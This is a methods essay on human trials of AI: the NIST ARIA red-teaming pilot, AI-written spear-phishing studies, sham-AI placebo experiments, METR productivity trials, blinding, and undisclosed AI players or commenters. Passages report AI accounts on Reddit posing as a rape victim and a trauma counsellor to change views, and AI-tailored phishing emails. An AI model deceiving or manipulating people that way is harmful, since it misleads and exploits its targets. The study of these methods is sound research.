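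Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to a pilot. The tasks were to give information about a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs and plan trips. Under the instructions in the pilot report from NIST (2025), red-teamers had to make an application reveal spoilers or withhold harmless information, while field testers had to learn about a series without having it spoilt. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.

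NIST gives example scores for three applications. The ones below are for breaking the application's rules, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

All three applications scored higher in red-teaming than in field testing, as one would expect. But these are index scores, so the television guide's 5.40 does not mean that it failed 54 per cent of the time, and NIST gives no margins of error. Annotators also struggled to judge violations. Before NIST calibrated their judgements, in 111 of the 741 cases where they answered the question, they could not decide whether an application had broken a rule.

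The overall risk scores, which include other judgements and the testers' own opinions, are less consistent. The trip planner got its worst score in red-teaming (2.88), the television guide in field testing (4.29) and the meal planner in model testing (6.30). A company that relied on red-teaming alone would have missed the worst score for two of the three. However, some of the variation may come from the questionnaires, which differed partly between the kinds of test.

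In its plans for ARIA, NIST expects field testing to show who is actually exposed to what, and how often. The pilot's field testers had set tasks and knew they were in a test, conditions NIST calls "pseudo-real world". For example, someone halfway through a favourite series may ask about it more carefully than someone told to imagine being in that position. Testers in this kind of field test are not trying to cause failures, but they know they are being studied, so the test still does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

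The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes another ARIA event, in which about 40 researchers found 139 ways to make AI systems fail in two days. This count is useful to engineers who have to fix the systems, but it isn't a success rate. The pilot's questionnaire included questions about how many attacks red-teamers had tried and how many had worked. Calculating a success rate, even among testers, requires at least those two numbers.

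### When people are the targets

In studies of AI-written phishing, researchers test whether people fall for fraudulent messages, for instance by clicking on a link. Because the participants are the targets of the attack, telling them what the study is about may put them on their guard and change the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

Parsons, Mccormac and colleagues (2013), in *Phishing for the Truth*, measured this effect before AI-written phishing existed. They asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role play and told half of them that the study was about identifying phishing. Those who knew handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing from real mail, not just more suspicious of every email. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the warning just by adjusting for a general increase in suspicion.

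A cover story avoids the warning by giving participants an incomplete or misleading account of the study. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) told 101 volunteers that they would receive "targeted marketing emails" based on their background. The researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would record clicks. A university ethics board had reviewed the plan, and the researchers fully debriefed participants after the study.

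Heiding and colleagues randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25. The share who clicked on a link was 12 per cent for an ordinary phishing email, 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for emails by an AI and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. With groups this small, the matching figures for the AI and the experts are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points either way. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same general offer, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient, so the study did not isolate the effect of who wrote the emails.

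Despite the cover story, volunteers still knew they were in a study. They expected emails from a research project and may have thought them safer than unexpected mail at work. Some may not have seen the emails. Only 60 of the 101 either claimed their reward within a week or clicked on a link, so Heiding and colleagues suggest that the real click rates could be higher. But dividing the clicks by 60 would exaggerate the rates, because anyone who clicked was automatically counted among the 60.

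The timing of the debriefing also matters. In this study, people who clicked went straight to a survey asking why they had clicked and whether anything had seemed suspicious. They could then have warned friends who had not yet received their email. Researchers can reduce this risk by sending all the emails at about the same time or by waiting until everyone has responded before asking questions.

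Other researchers use no cover story and ask people for their opinions. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) rated AI-written phishing emails and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), people ranked text messages written for them by an AI or a human and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click. The researchers say this does not estimate real-life click rates.

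Such rankings may still show which message is more convincing if being on guard does not change the order. It might change the order, because a careful reader may spot a clumsy message at once but still believe a well-researched one. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* considers experiments on unaware users at work more realistic than laboratory studies, including those that use deception, especially for measuring absolute rather than relative effects.

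Warning participants can also be an appropriate part of a test. A company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs to know how well they spot it after training. But staff may see a phishing email between meetings, months after the training, whereas participants who learn a study's purpose just before it starts have little else to think about. The company would get a better forecast by training some staff, waiting a few months and then sending them harmless test emails without further warning.

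## Users and judges who expect something of AI

People who know that a test is about phishing read their email differently, and people who have heard that an AI is clever may likewise use it or rate its work differently. Expectations can differ even among people who all know that a tool is an AI. One may expect it to save an hour, and another may expect it to make mistakes. Participants in a trial can therefore know the same things about a system as its future users will, but expect something different from it.

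### Measuring expectation with a sham AI

The placebo effect of AI is an improvement that comes from believing that an AI is helping. Researchers measure it with a sham AI, a system that they describe as an AI but that does nothing. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, by contrast, a hidden human does the AI's work.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, an early example, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adapting the puzzles to help. There was no AI, but those who believed there was expected to do better, and afterwards still thought they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, although good solvers may have expected more because they knew they were good.

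A sham AI can also serve as a control for a real one. Suppose people solve 20 puzzles without help, 22 with a sham AI and 27 with a real AI. In a trial without the sham, the AI would appear to add 7 puzzles, although 2 of them came from expectation. The other 5 are the AI's contribution, provided people expect as much from the sham as from the real AI. This may stop being true once they notice that only the real one works.

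### Small gains from an AI that did nothing

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether belief in an AI improves actual performance. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. The researchers told them that an AI would read their stress through electrodes on their fingers and adjust the pace. Each of the 64 participants did 200 trials with the AI "on" and 200 with it "off", in either order. The pace actually varied at random throughout.

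With the AI "on", participants answered in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611 with it "off", and got 90.07 per cent right instead of 89.35. Their estimates from before and after the task put the average gain at about 13 correct answers in 200, but the actual gain was between one and two.

Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model in which people gather noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. According to this model, participants gathered evidence faster with the AI "on" and waited for slightly more of it before answering, which would explain why they were faster and more accurate.

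Even this small gain is open to doubt. The analysis allowed for differences in people's overall speed but apparently not in how they responded to the sham, and that omission can make an average effect look more certain than it is. A rough calculation from the reported effect size gives a 95 per cent interval from 22 milliseconds faster to 8 milliseconds slower.

Only 27 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, while another 27 had some doubts and 10 had not believed in it. The effect was about the same regardless of their answer, which would be surprising if belief caused it. But Kloft and colleagues asked only after revealing the deception, when some people may have claimed to have seen through it. The screen also showed throughout whether the AI was "on", so participants may have tried harder when they thought it was supposed to help.

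About half of the participants had read that the AI made people perform worse and feel more stressed, but this made no clear difference to their speed or accuracy. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the same negative description and gave their expectations without doing the task. Even those who had to pass a comprehension test expected to do slightly better overall with the AI. Researchers therefore can't rely on a discouraging description to cancel out people's optimism.

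The more recent *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) found no gain in performance. The researchers had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, which they described as a plain mouse in one round, a mouse with predictive AI in another, and a mouse whose AI responded to body signals in a third. Expected performance rose from 3.61 on a seven-point scale for the plain mouse to 5.57 and 5.64 for the two "AI" versions. A combined measure of speed and accuracy barely changed (5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second), and error rates, workload and usability ratings did not differ significantly.

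In interviews, participants nevertheless described the predictive version as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected deception. Asking them what they thought of the mouse would have given a very different result from measuring how well they used it.

The two experiments are compatible, because the Aalto gain in speed was only about 1 per cent and von Felten and colleagues designed their study to detect medium-sized effects. In both, people expected more when they thought an AI was helping, but neither gives strong evidence that higher expectations improve performance.

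### One mental-health chatbot with three descriptions

Expectations may matter more when the outcome is an opinion. For *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues recruited 310 people to talk to a mental-health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They randomly assigned participants to be told that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. About half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

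Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

| | Described as having no motives | Described as manipulative | Described as caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3: gave effective advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA: gave effective advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

The description significantly affected all three ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot but none of the ratings of ELIZA. Participants found ELIZA repetitive and often nonsensical, and a favorable description evidently could not make up for that. The effect of a description, like that of an AI label, can therefore depend on the system.

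Calling the GPT-3 chatbot manipulative reduced trust but barely affected ratings of its advice. One reason may be that many people didn't believe the description. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, only 44 per cent of people told the chatbot was manipulative believed it, compared with 88 per cent of those told it was caring.

MIT News also reports a feedback loop, in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively and received more positive replies. This is plausible, but the analysis grouped people by what they believed at the end, not by the description they were randomly given. A bad conversation may have convinced people that the chatbot was manipulative, rather than that belief making the conversation go badly. The study also did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved, so it cannot show whether the caring description made the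 advice more useful or only more popular.

### Better ratings without better work

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, measured both opinions and the quality of participants' work. They assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, but first showed them a page describing that model, a better one or a weaker one. Participants then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

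Before starting the tasks, people who had read about a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. The gap was smaller after three tasks but remained. The quality of the work depended on the real model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

The description may still have affected quality. From the reported figures, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of making the description one step more flattering runs from about 0.1 standard deviations worse to 0.4 better. The study could therefore have missed an effect nearly as large as that of a better real model, which improved quality by 0.44 standard deviations per level.

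On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, while those with an undersold model worked with it more collaboratively. But two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest models, and two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. Participants may have sent more messages because the weaker models kept giving them bad acronyms, not because of what they had read.

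### Why these trials can rarely be blinded

When a trial gives a chatbot to only some participants, everyone can see whether they have one, whereas a drug trial can hide who gets the drug by using pills that look identical. Participants with the chatbot may expect to do well, while those without it may lose heart or try especially hard to show that they don't need it.

A sham works for an AI that supposedly makes adjustments in the background, as in the Aalto experiment, but not for a chatbot or a coding assistant, because people will soon notice if it gives no useful answers. Researchers can instead compare two working systems without saying which is which, though this measures the difference between them, not the value of having an AI at all.

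Another option is to give the control group something that seems equally promising. *A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) reports a trial whose control group had no alternative activity. The researchers acknowledge that expectation, novelty or simply playing a game could explain part of the improvement. They recommend comparing the game with a similar one that doesn't use AI. Players of both games would then have some reason to expect relief, although researchers would still need to ask how much they expected.

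### Developers' estimates of their own speed

A trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how far people's impressions can be from the measured result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced software developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers could choose whether to use it.

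The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. After the study, they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39). Experts in economics and machine learning, who did not take part, had also predicted time savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The developers logged their own hours, so their beliefs could have affected the measured result. But developers who thought AI was saving time would, if anything, have logged too few hours for tasks with AI, and correcting for this would make the slowdown larger. Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings for most of the work and analysed 143 hours of them in detail.

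The AI was real and the developers' optimism did not make them faster, so this was not a placebo effect. It shows that months of experience may do little to correct people's impressions of a tool. The 19 per cent figure is weak evidence about today's AI, which is far more capable.

### When participants refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger.

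The main reason was that developers expected so much of AI that many no longer wanted to do half their work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

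Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 80 per cent of the time on two of them and 5 per cent on the other eight. The average saving is 20 per cent. If the developer keeps the first two out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5 per cent, even if everyone records their time perfectly.

A reanalysis of METR's data fits this explanation. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. Developers therefore seem to have been partly able to predict which tasks AI would help with, so the tasks they held back may well have been the ones AI would have sped up most.

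METR is considering several changes to the design, some of which would create new problems. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from holding tasks back, but would make the tasks less like their real work. Allowing each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also help with the choice of tasks, but people who refuse to work without AI would be even less likely to join. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more of them to accept the restriction. METR also plans to use records of ordinary work and more careful questionnaires.

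Questionnaires avoid the problem of refusal, but they again rely on people's impressions. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also have been overrepresented.

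### Readers who don't know who wrote an answer

Hiding the source is much easier when people only judge finished work. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 846 people each saw up to five questions from popular websites. For each question, they chose between an answer by a human and one by an AI. The researchers showed the sources to 401 of them and hid the sources from the other 445.

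Readers chose the AI's answer 71 per cent of the time when they did not know the source and 67 per cent when they did. Despite the study's title, they clearly favoured the AI even then. If every choice is treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the drop is about 0.6 to 6.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because each reader made several choices. The researchers' significance test does not properly account for this because it grouped the choices by readers' gender instead of by reader.

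A small average change can also hide strong reactions. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research in which disclosing the use of AI lowered quality ratings on average, but some readers became highly critical and others did not react at all. If a trial has only three or four judges and they know the source, the result may depend heavily on which kind of reader they are.

Hiding the source prevents judges from reacting to a label, but they may still guess who wrote a text. Morabito and colleagues point out that concealing a model's name only works if people can't recognise the model from its output. Researchers can ask judges to guess the source after rating the texts, and check whether the guesses are more accurate than chance.

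Hiding the source also leaves differences between the texts themselves. The human answers in the experiment averaged 265 words, while the averages for the four AI models ranged from 283 to 351. Readers may have preferred the AI's answers because they were longer or looked more thorough, and hiding the source can't separate these reasons from accuracy. A reader who doesn't know why insects fly into lights may prefer a well-written wrong answer, so someone also has to check the facts.

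A preference for AI writing in one blinded comparison may not hold for other kinds of writing. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), research assistants who did not know the source chose product descriptions by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 28 per cent of the time and its summaries of scientific papers 60 per cent of the time.

Removing the source label from only some texts can create a new bias. In *Label Over Logic*, participants saw comments with various source labels and comments with none, and they overwhelmingly ranked the unlabelled ones last. A missing label may look like an attempt to hide something when other texts have one. Researchers who want to hide the source should therefore hide it for every text a judge sees.

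Blinded judges can score people's work without knowing who used an AI. This protects the scores from the judges' expectations but not from the users'. Someone who expects an AI to be excellent may submit a poor first draft unchanged, and the judges will correctly give it a low score. If users outside the trial will have the same expectations, the trial's results should include the effects of this carelessness.

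### Which measures expectation affects least

Expectations can most easily sway ratings of satisfaction, usefulness and time saved, because people can change a rating without changing what they do. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played one round of a game with an AI's help rated their success in a later, unassisted round higher than people who had never had help did, but their scores in that round were not reliably higher. Across all participants, perceived and actual success correlated at 0.41, so ratings accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in scores.

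Predictions have the same weakness. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) asked 600 people how long simple tasks would take them alone and with help. Some were asked about help from an AI and others about help from another participant. Compared with the times of people who actually did the tasks, the predictions overestimated how much AI would help.

Times and errors that a computer records are less vulnerable to expectation, which can affect them only by changing what people do, for instance by making them concentrate harder. Participants who log their own hours can more easily make mistakes, especially if they work on something else while an AI agent runs, as some of METR's developers did.

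Objective measures can still be misleading. Becker and colleagues criticise studies that count lines of code, because AI can produce longer code that does nothing extra. Time alone can also mislead if people finish sooner by doing worse work. A trial of a coding assistant would do better to fix the tasks in advance, record time automatically, run tests the developers have not seen, and have blinded reviewers score the code.

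When the outcome that matters is a feeling, such as whether a game relieves stress, researchers have to ask people how they feel, because a pulse reading can't replace their answers. Researchers then have to control for expectation through the comparison group. They should also ask everyone before the trial how much they expect to improve, because two games that seem equally promising to the researchers may not seem so to the players.

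## Trials that hide or misstate who is an AI

An AI is harder to hide when participants talk to it or play against it than when they read a finished text it wrote, because its speed, style and mistakes can give it away. Researchers can say nothing about the source, tell everyone that a partner may be an AI, mislabel the source for some participants, or have a hidden human play the AI's part.

### Saying nothing about the source

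In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people held ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. The researchers did not mention that a teammate might be an AI. They waited until the end to ask participants whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, and participants could answer that they were not sure.

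Most people in such a study will assume their partners are human unless something makes them suspicious. Comparing AI partners with human ones then gives something close to the source effect, with little label effect mixed in. Participants still know they are in a study, and the design cannot show how they would treat a partner they knew was an AI.

Trials that don't say who is an AI can still mislead participants. In *Beyond Words* (2025), researchers did not tell participants whether their chat partner was a human or an AI, but first put them in a virtual waiting room to make a human partner seem more believable.

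Meta also didn't tell players they were facing an AI when it tested Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so success depends on winning other people's trust. Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents.

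In the paper's supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for the secrecy. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected players who knew about it to be biased for or against cooperating with it. In their earlier experiments with a version of the game without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it.

The website told users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players, but the researchers did not tell players when a particular game included Cicero. Afterwards they informed everyone and asked permission to publish conversations. A general notice is a weak form of consent, since many players may never have read it, but Vice describes the site's community as extremely receptive to the research team.

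No message during the games suggested that anyone thought Cicero was an AI. One player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game. The other players' silence is weak evidence that they noticed nothing, because a Diplomacy player who spots a bot may prefer to exploit the discovery quietly. Bakhtin and colleagues think time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed, as each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes.

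Cicero's score is therefore a good measure of how well it plays against people who mostly think it is human, but it would be a poor predictor of its results in a league that announced which player was the AI.

### Telling everyone that a partner may be an AI

DeepMind was more open with AlphaStar, its AI for the strategy video game StarCraft II. In July 2019 the game's publisher, Blizzard, invited European players to opt in to matches against AlphaStar. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, players who opted in might meet it in an ordinary ranked match but would not know which one. The result would count towards their rating as usual, and they could opt out at any time.

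DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies, which they might not do if they knew they were facing AlphaStar. In an earlier match, in January 2019, the professional player MaNa knew he was facing AlphaStar and beat it by exploiting a blatant failure in how it managed its units, as AI Impacts recounts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

Players who opted in agreed not to be told which of their matches were against AlphaStar. Blizzard also kept the number and timing of these matches secret. If AlphaStar appears in one match out of several hundred, a player has little reason to treat any particular opponent as a machine. But people who opt in may differ from other players, for instance in being more curious about AI. Blizzard mentioned no plan in its announcement to ask players whether they thought they had faced a human or AlphaStar, and without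 their answers it is hard to know how well the disguise worked.

People will be more suspicious if AI partners are common. *AI or Human?* (2025) told 34 people that they would take part in a Turing test, in which people try to tell whether they are dealing with a machine. An AI operated a robot for half of them, and a human operated it for the other half. The warning made sense because guessing was the point of the experiment. In a trial of a sales bot, the same warning would encourage customers to look for clues instead of listening to the offer.

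This design avoids false statements and gives everyone the same expectations at the start. It measures how people treat a partner when they are unsure whether it is an AI. In the games described earlier, people who did not know whether ChatGPT was making the decisions behaved much as they would towards a human, but a long conversation gives people more time to wonder what they are talking to.

### False labels

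Researchers need false labels to test all four combinations of the actual source, human or AI, and what participants believe the source to be. With all four, they can estimate the source effect, the label effect and their interaction.

This works only if people believe the labels, so researchers should ask participants at the end both what they were told about their partner and what they thought the partner was, as in *A Cracked Mirror* (2026). Participants who get the first question wrong missed or forgot the label, while those who answer it correctly but disagree with the label doubted it. A clearer label may help those who missed or forgot it, but not those who doubted it.

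A false human label is also hard to keep up in a live conversation, as the health-conspiracy debates showed.

Researchers can often learn what they need without lying. To estimate the label effect for an AI, they can pair everyone with an AI, tell some people so, and tell the rest nothing. They need a false label mainly to find out how people treat a human they believe is an AI, and few practical decisions depend on that.

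### Wizard-of-Oz studies

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human operator watches or listens to the participant and chooses what the system says or does, often by pressing buttons for prepared replies. Researchers usually explain the trick at the end, but sometimes they never do. The method lets them study how people might behave around a machine that nobody can build yet. The AV experiments with hidden drivers used the same idea.

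Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, summarise the criticisms. One is that participants are dealing with another human, so the findings may not hold for a real machine. An operator understands jokes and half-finished sentences, and makes different mistakes from an AI. In the notation used earlier, the study measures Y(human, AI), while the product's designers want to know Y(AI, AI). Another criticism is that engineers who test robots this way get little practice in making them recover from their own errors. Critics also object to the deception.

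Nasir and colleagues tested whether the deception is necessary. They had 29 people play Connect 4 alongside a robot, against a computer. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout. The robot told nine people that it was autonomous, told eleven that a human was controlling it, and told the other nine nothing about who controlled it.

Of the eleven people who were truthfully told that a human controlled the robot, only three believed it. Of the nine who were told that the robot was autonomous, four believed it. People seem to have relied more on their existing ideas about robots than on what the robot told them.

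When the robot asked participants to prove they were human, those told it was autonomous tried harder than those told about the operator. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how intelligent they found it. Nasir and colleagues suggest that researchers may not always need to hide the operator. The experiment is weak support for that, because each group had about ten people and so few participants believed what they were told about the robot.

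Language models can now hold many of the conversations that once needed a human operator, but a fake AI still lets researchers control its mistakes. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose low-carbohydrate ingredients with advice from a "simulated AI". The researchers wrote the advice so that it would be right 75 per cent of the time. This let them study how people respond to a certain kind of error, but not how often a real system would make it.

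### Speed, style and suspicion of humans

Speed is often the most obvious clue that a writer is an AI. In the persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second.

Researchers can slow an AI down and shorten its replies, but this may change what they are testing. Hackenburg and colleagues did this to find out why the AI was so persuasive. At full speed, it shifted people's attitudes by 4.1 percentage points more than specially coached debaters did. When it was limited to human message length and speed, its advantage disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). A company that disguised its chatbot this way for a blinded trial could badly underestimate the version it plans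 to release.

People also draw the wrong conclusions from the clues they notice. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI agents in small online teams and collected 1,572 guesses about teammates from 786 people. Participants often mentioned quick or scripted replies when they suspected an AI, but these impressions were only weakly related to whether the teammate was one. Overall, their guesses were not significantly better than chance. A computer analysis separated AIs from humans very accurately, so the conversations did contain useful clues. People may learn to use them, so a disguise that works now could fail by next year.

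Participants also judged human teammates to be AIs in 28 per cent of cases, although nobody had told them to expect one. A general suspicion of bots can therefore affect how people treat human partners. If people cooperate 10 points less with a partner they think is an AI, and 28 per cent of participants wrongly suspect their human partner, the suspicion would lower measured cooperation with humans by 2.8 points.

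### Measuring whether blinding worked

At the end of a trial, researchers can ask participants whether they think they dealt with a human or an AI, or are unsure. A blinding index summarizes the answers as a single number. To calculate Bang's index, a version medical researchers use in drug trials, researchers take each group separately, subtract the number of wrong guesses from the number of right ones, and divide by the number of people who answered, including the unsure. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly.

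The first two rows below are an invented trial, and the last two use Yan and colleagues' counts.

| Partner | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Unsure | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial: AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | +0.40 |
| Invented trial: human | 20 | 60 | 20 | +0.40 |
| Yan and colleagues: AI | 217 | 358 | 110 | −0.21 |
| Yan and colleagues: human | 245 | 495 | 147 | +0.28 |

The index for the AI in the invented trial is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.40. Both groups have clearly positive scores, so the blinding failed.

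Participants in Yan and colleagues' study tended to guess that a teammate was human, whether the teammate was a human (+0.28) or an AI (−0.21). Researchers have to look at both numbers together, because the +0.28 alone could be mistaken for evidence that people could recognise a human teammate.

Comparing the share of people who guessed "AI" in each group also helps. In the invented trial, 60 per cent of people with an AI partner guessed "AI", compared with 20 per cent of those with a human partner, a gap of 40 points. In Yan and colleagues' study, the shares were 32 and 28 per cent. If each guess is treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for that 4-point gap is about −0.5 to 8.6 points, so participants may have been slightly able to spot the AI.

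This gap is roughly the share of the label effect that gets mixed into the estimate of the source effect. Suppose again that believing a partner is an AI lowers cooperation by 10 points, and that unsure people behave as if the partner were human. In the invented trial, this error makes the AI look 0.4 × 10 = 4 points worse compared with a human. With Yan and colleagues' gap, the error would be only 0.4 points.

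Participants' guesses at the end about whether they talked to an AI may reflect how the conversation went. Someone persuaded by an AI may conclude that they were talking to a person. The guesses would then be related to the outcome even if what people believed about their partner had no effect on it. Asking earlier avoids some of this problem but may make people suspicious, so researchers could ask only a randomly chosen few partway through.

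Another approach is to show people parts of the interaction again afterwards. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants completed 40 rounds, then saw nine rounds from the beginning, middle and end again in random order and guessed who their partner had been in each. This could show which rounds aroused suspicion, although people may see clues in hindsight that they missed at the time.

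Researchers should ask participants what they believed before revealing who was an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, told participants which chat partner was the AI before asking whether it had convinced them that it was human, which made it easy for them to claim they had known all along.

### Dropping people who suspected an AI

Excluding participants who saw through the disguise can create a difference where none existed, even though it may seem sensible to leave out people who did not hold the belief being tested.

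Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to an AI partner and 100 to a human partner, and tell everyone that their partner is human. In each group, 30 people doubt this. Of these sceptics, 10 per cent agree to the partner's request, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Whether the partner is actually an AI doesn't affect anyone's decision. In each group, 3 sceptics and 35 others agree, which is 38 per cent.

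Now suppose that the 30 sceptics with an AI partner realise it is an AI, and the researchers drop them. Of the 70 people left, 35 agree, which is 50 per cent. The sceptics with a human partner suspect nothing and stay in, so that group remains at 38 per cent. The AI now appears 12 percentage points more persuasive than a human, although the two were equally good at persuading people.

Random assignment had put the same number of sceptics in each group, but the exclusions removed them from only one. Excluding the 87 doubters from the health-conspiracy debates raises the same concern. Dropping equal numbers from both groups might not solve the problem, because people who suspect a human partner may differ from those who suspect an AI.

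The main analysis should keep everyone in the group to which they were assigned. Researchers can report a second analysis without the participants who doubted what they were told, so that readers can see how much excluding them changes the result. They can also ask people how suspicious they are of bots in general before assigning anyone, and exclude the most suspicious then. The result applies to a narrower range of people, but the groups remain comparable.

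### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

In the best-known recent trial of a hidden AI, the participants did not know they were in a trial. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

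The anonymous draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) argues that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew someone was observing them. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. Some were generic, some imitated the community's style, and some were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from their posting history.

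Tailored AI replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and those in the community's style 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human comments. The Decoder reports that the 1,783 AI comments earned 137 deltas in total.

The comparison with humans is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers randomised the kind of AI reply, but the human comments came from people who chose to answer. An AI also selected each AI reply from 16 drafts, and the researchers avoided posts that required recent knowledge. They dropped posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If the replies affected whether people deleted their posts, dropping those posts creates the same problem as excluding doubters.

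According to the draft, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments, but the forum's rules may have discouraged them from doing so. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to explain that people could discuss the fake accounts without breaking one of those rules. By then, Reddit had removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service.

The moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had contacted them. In their post, *META*, they said that the forum banned undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Some of the persuasion may therefore have come from invented experience, which a human could also have used.

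The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media also found, in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the researchers had falsely told the profiling AI in its prompt that users had given informed consent.

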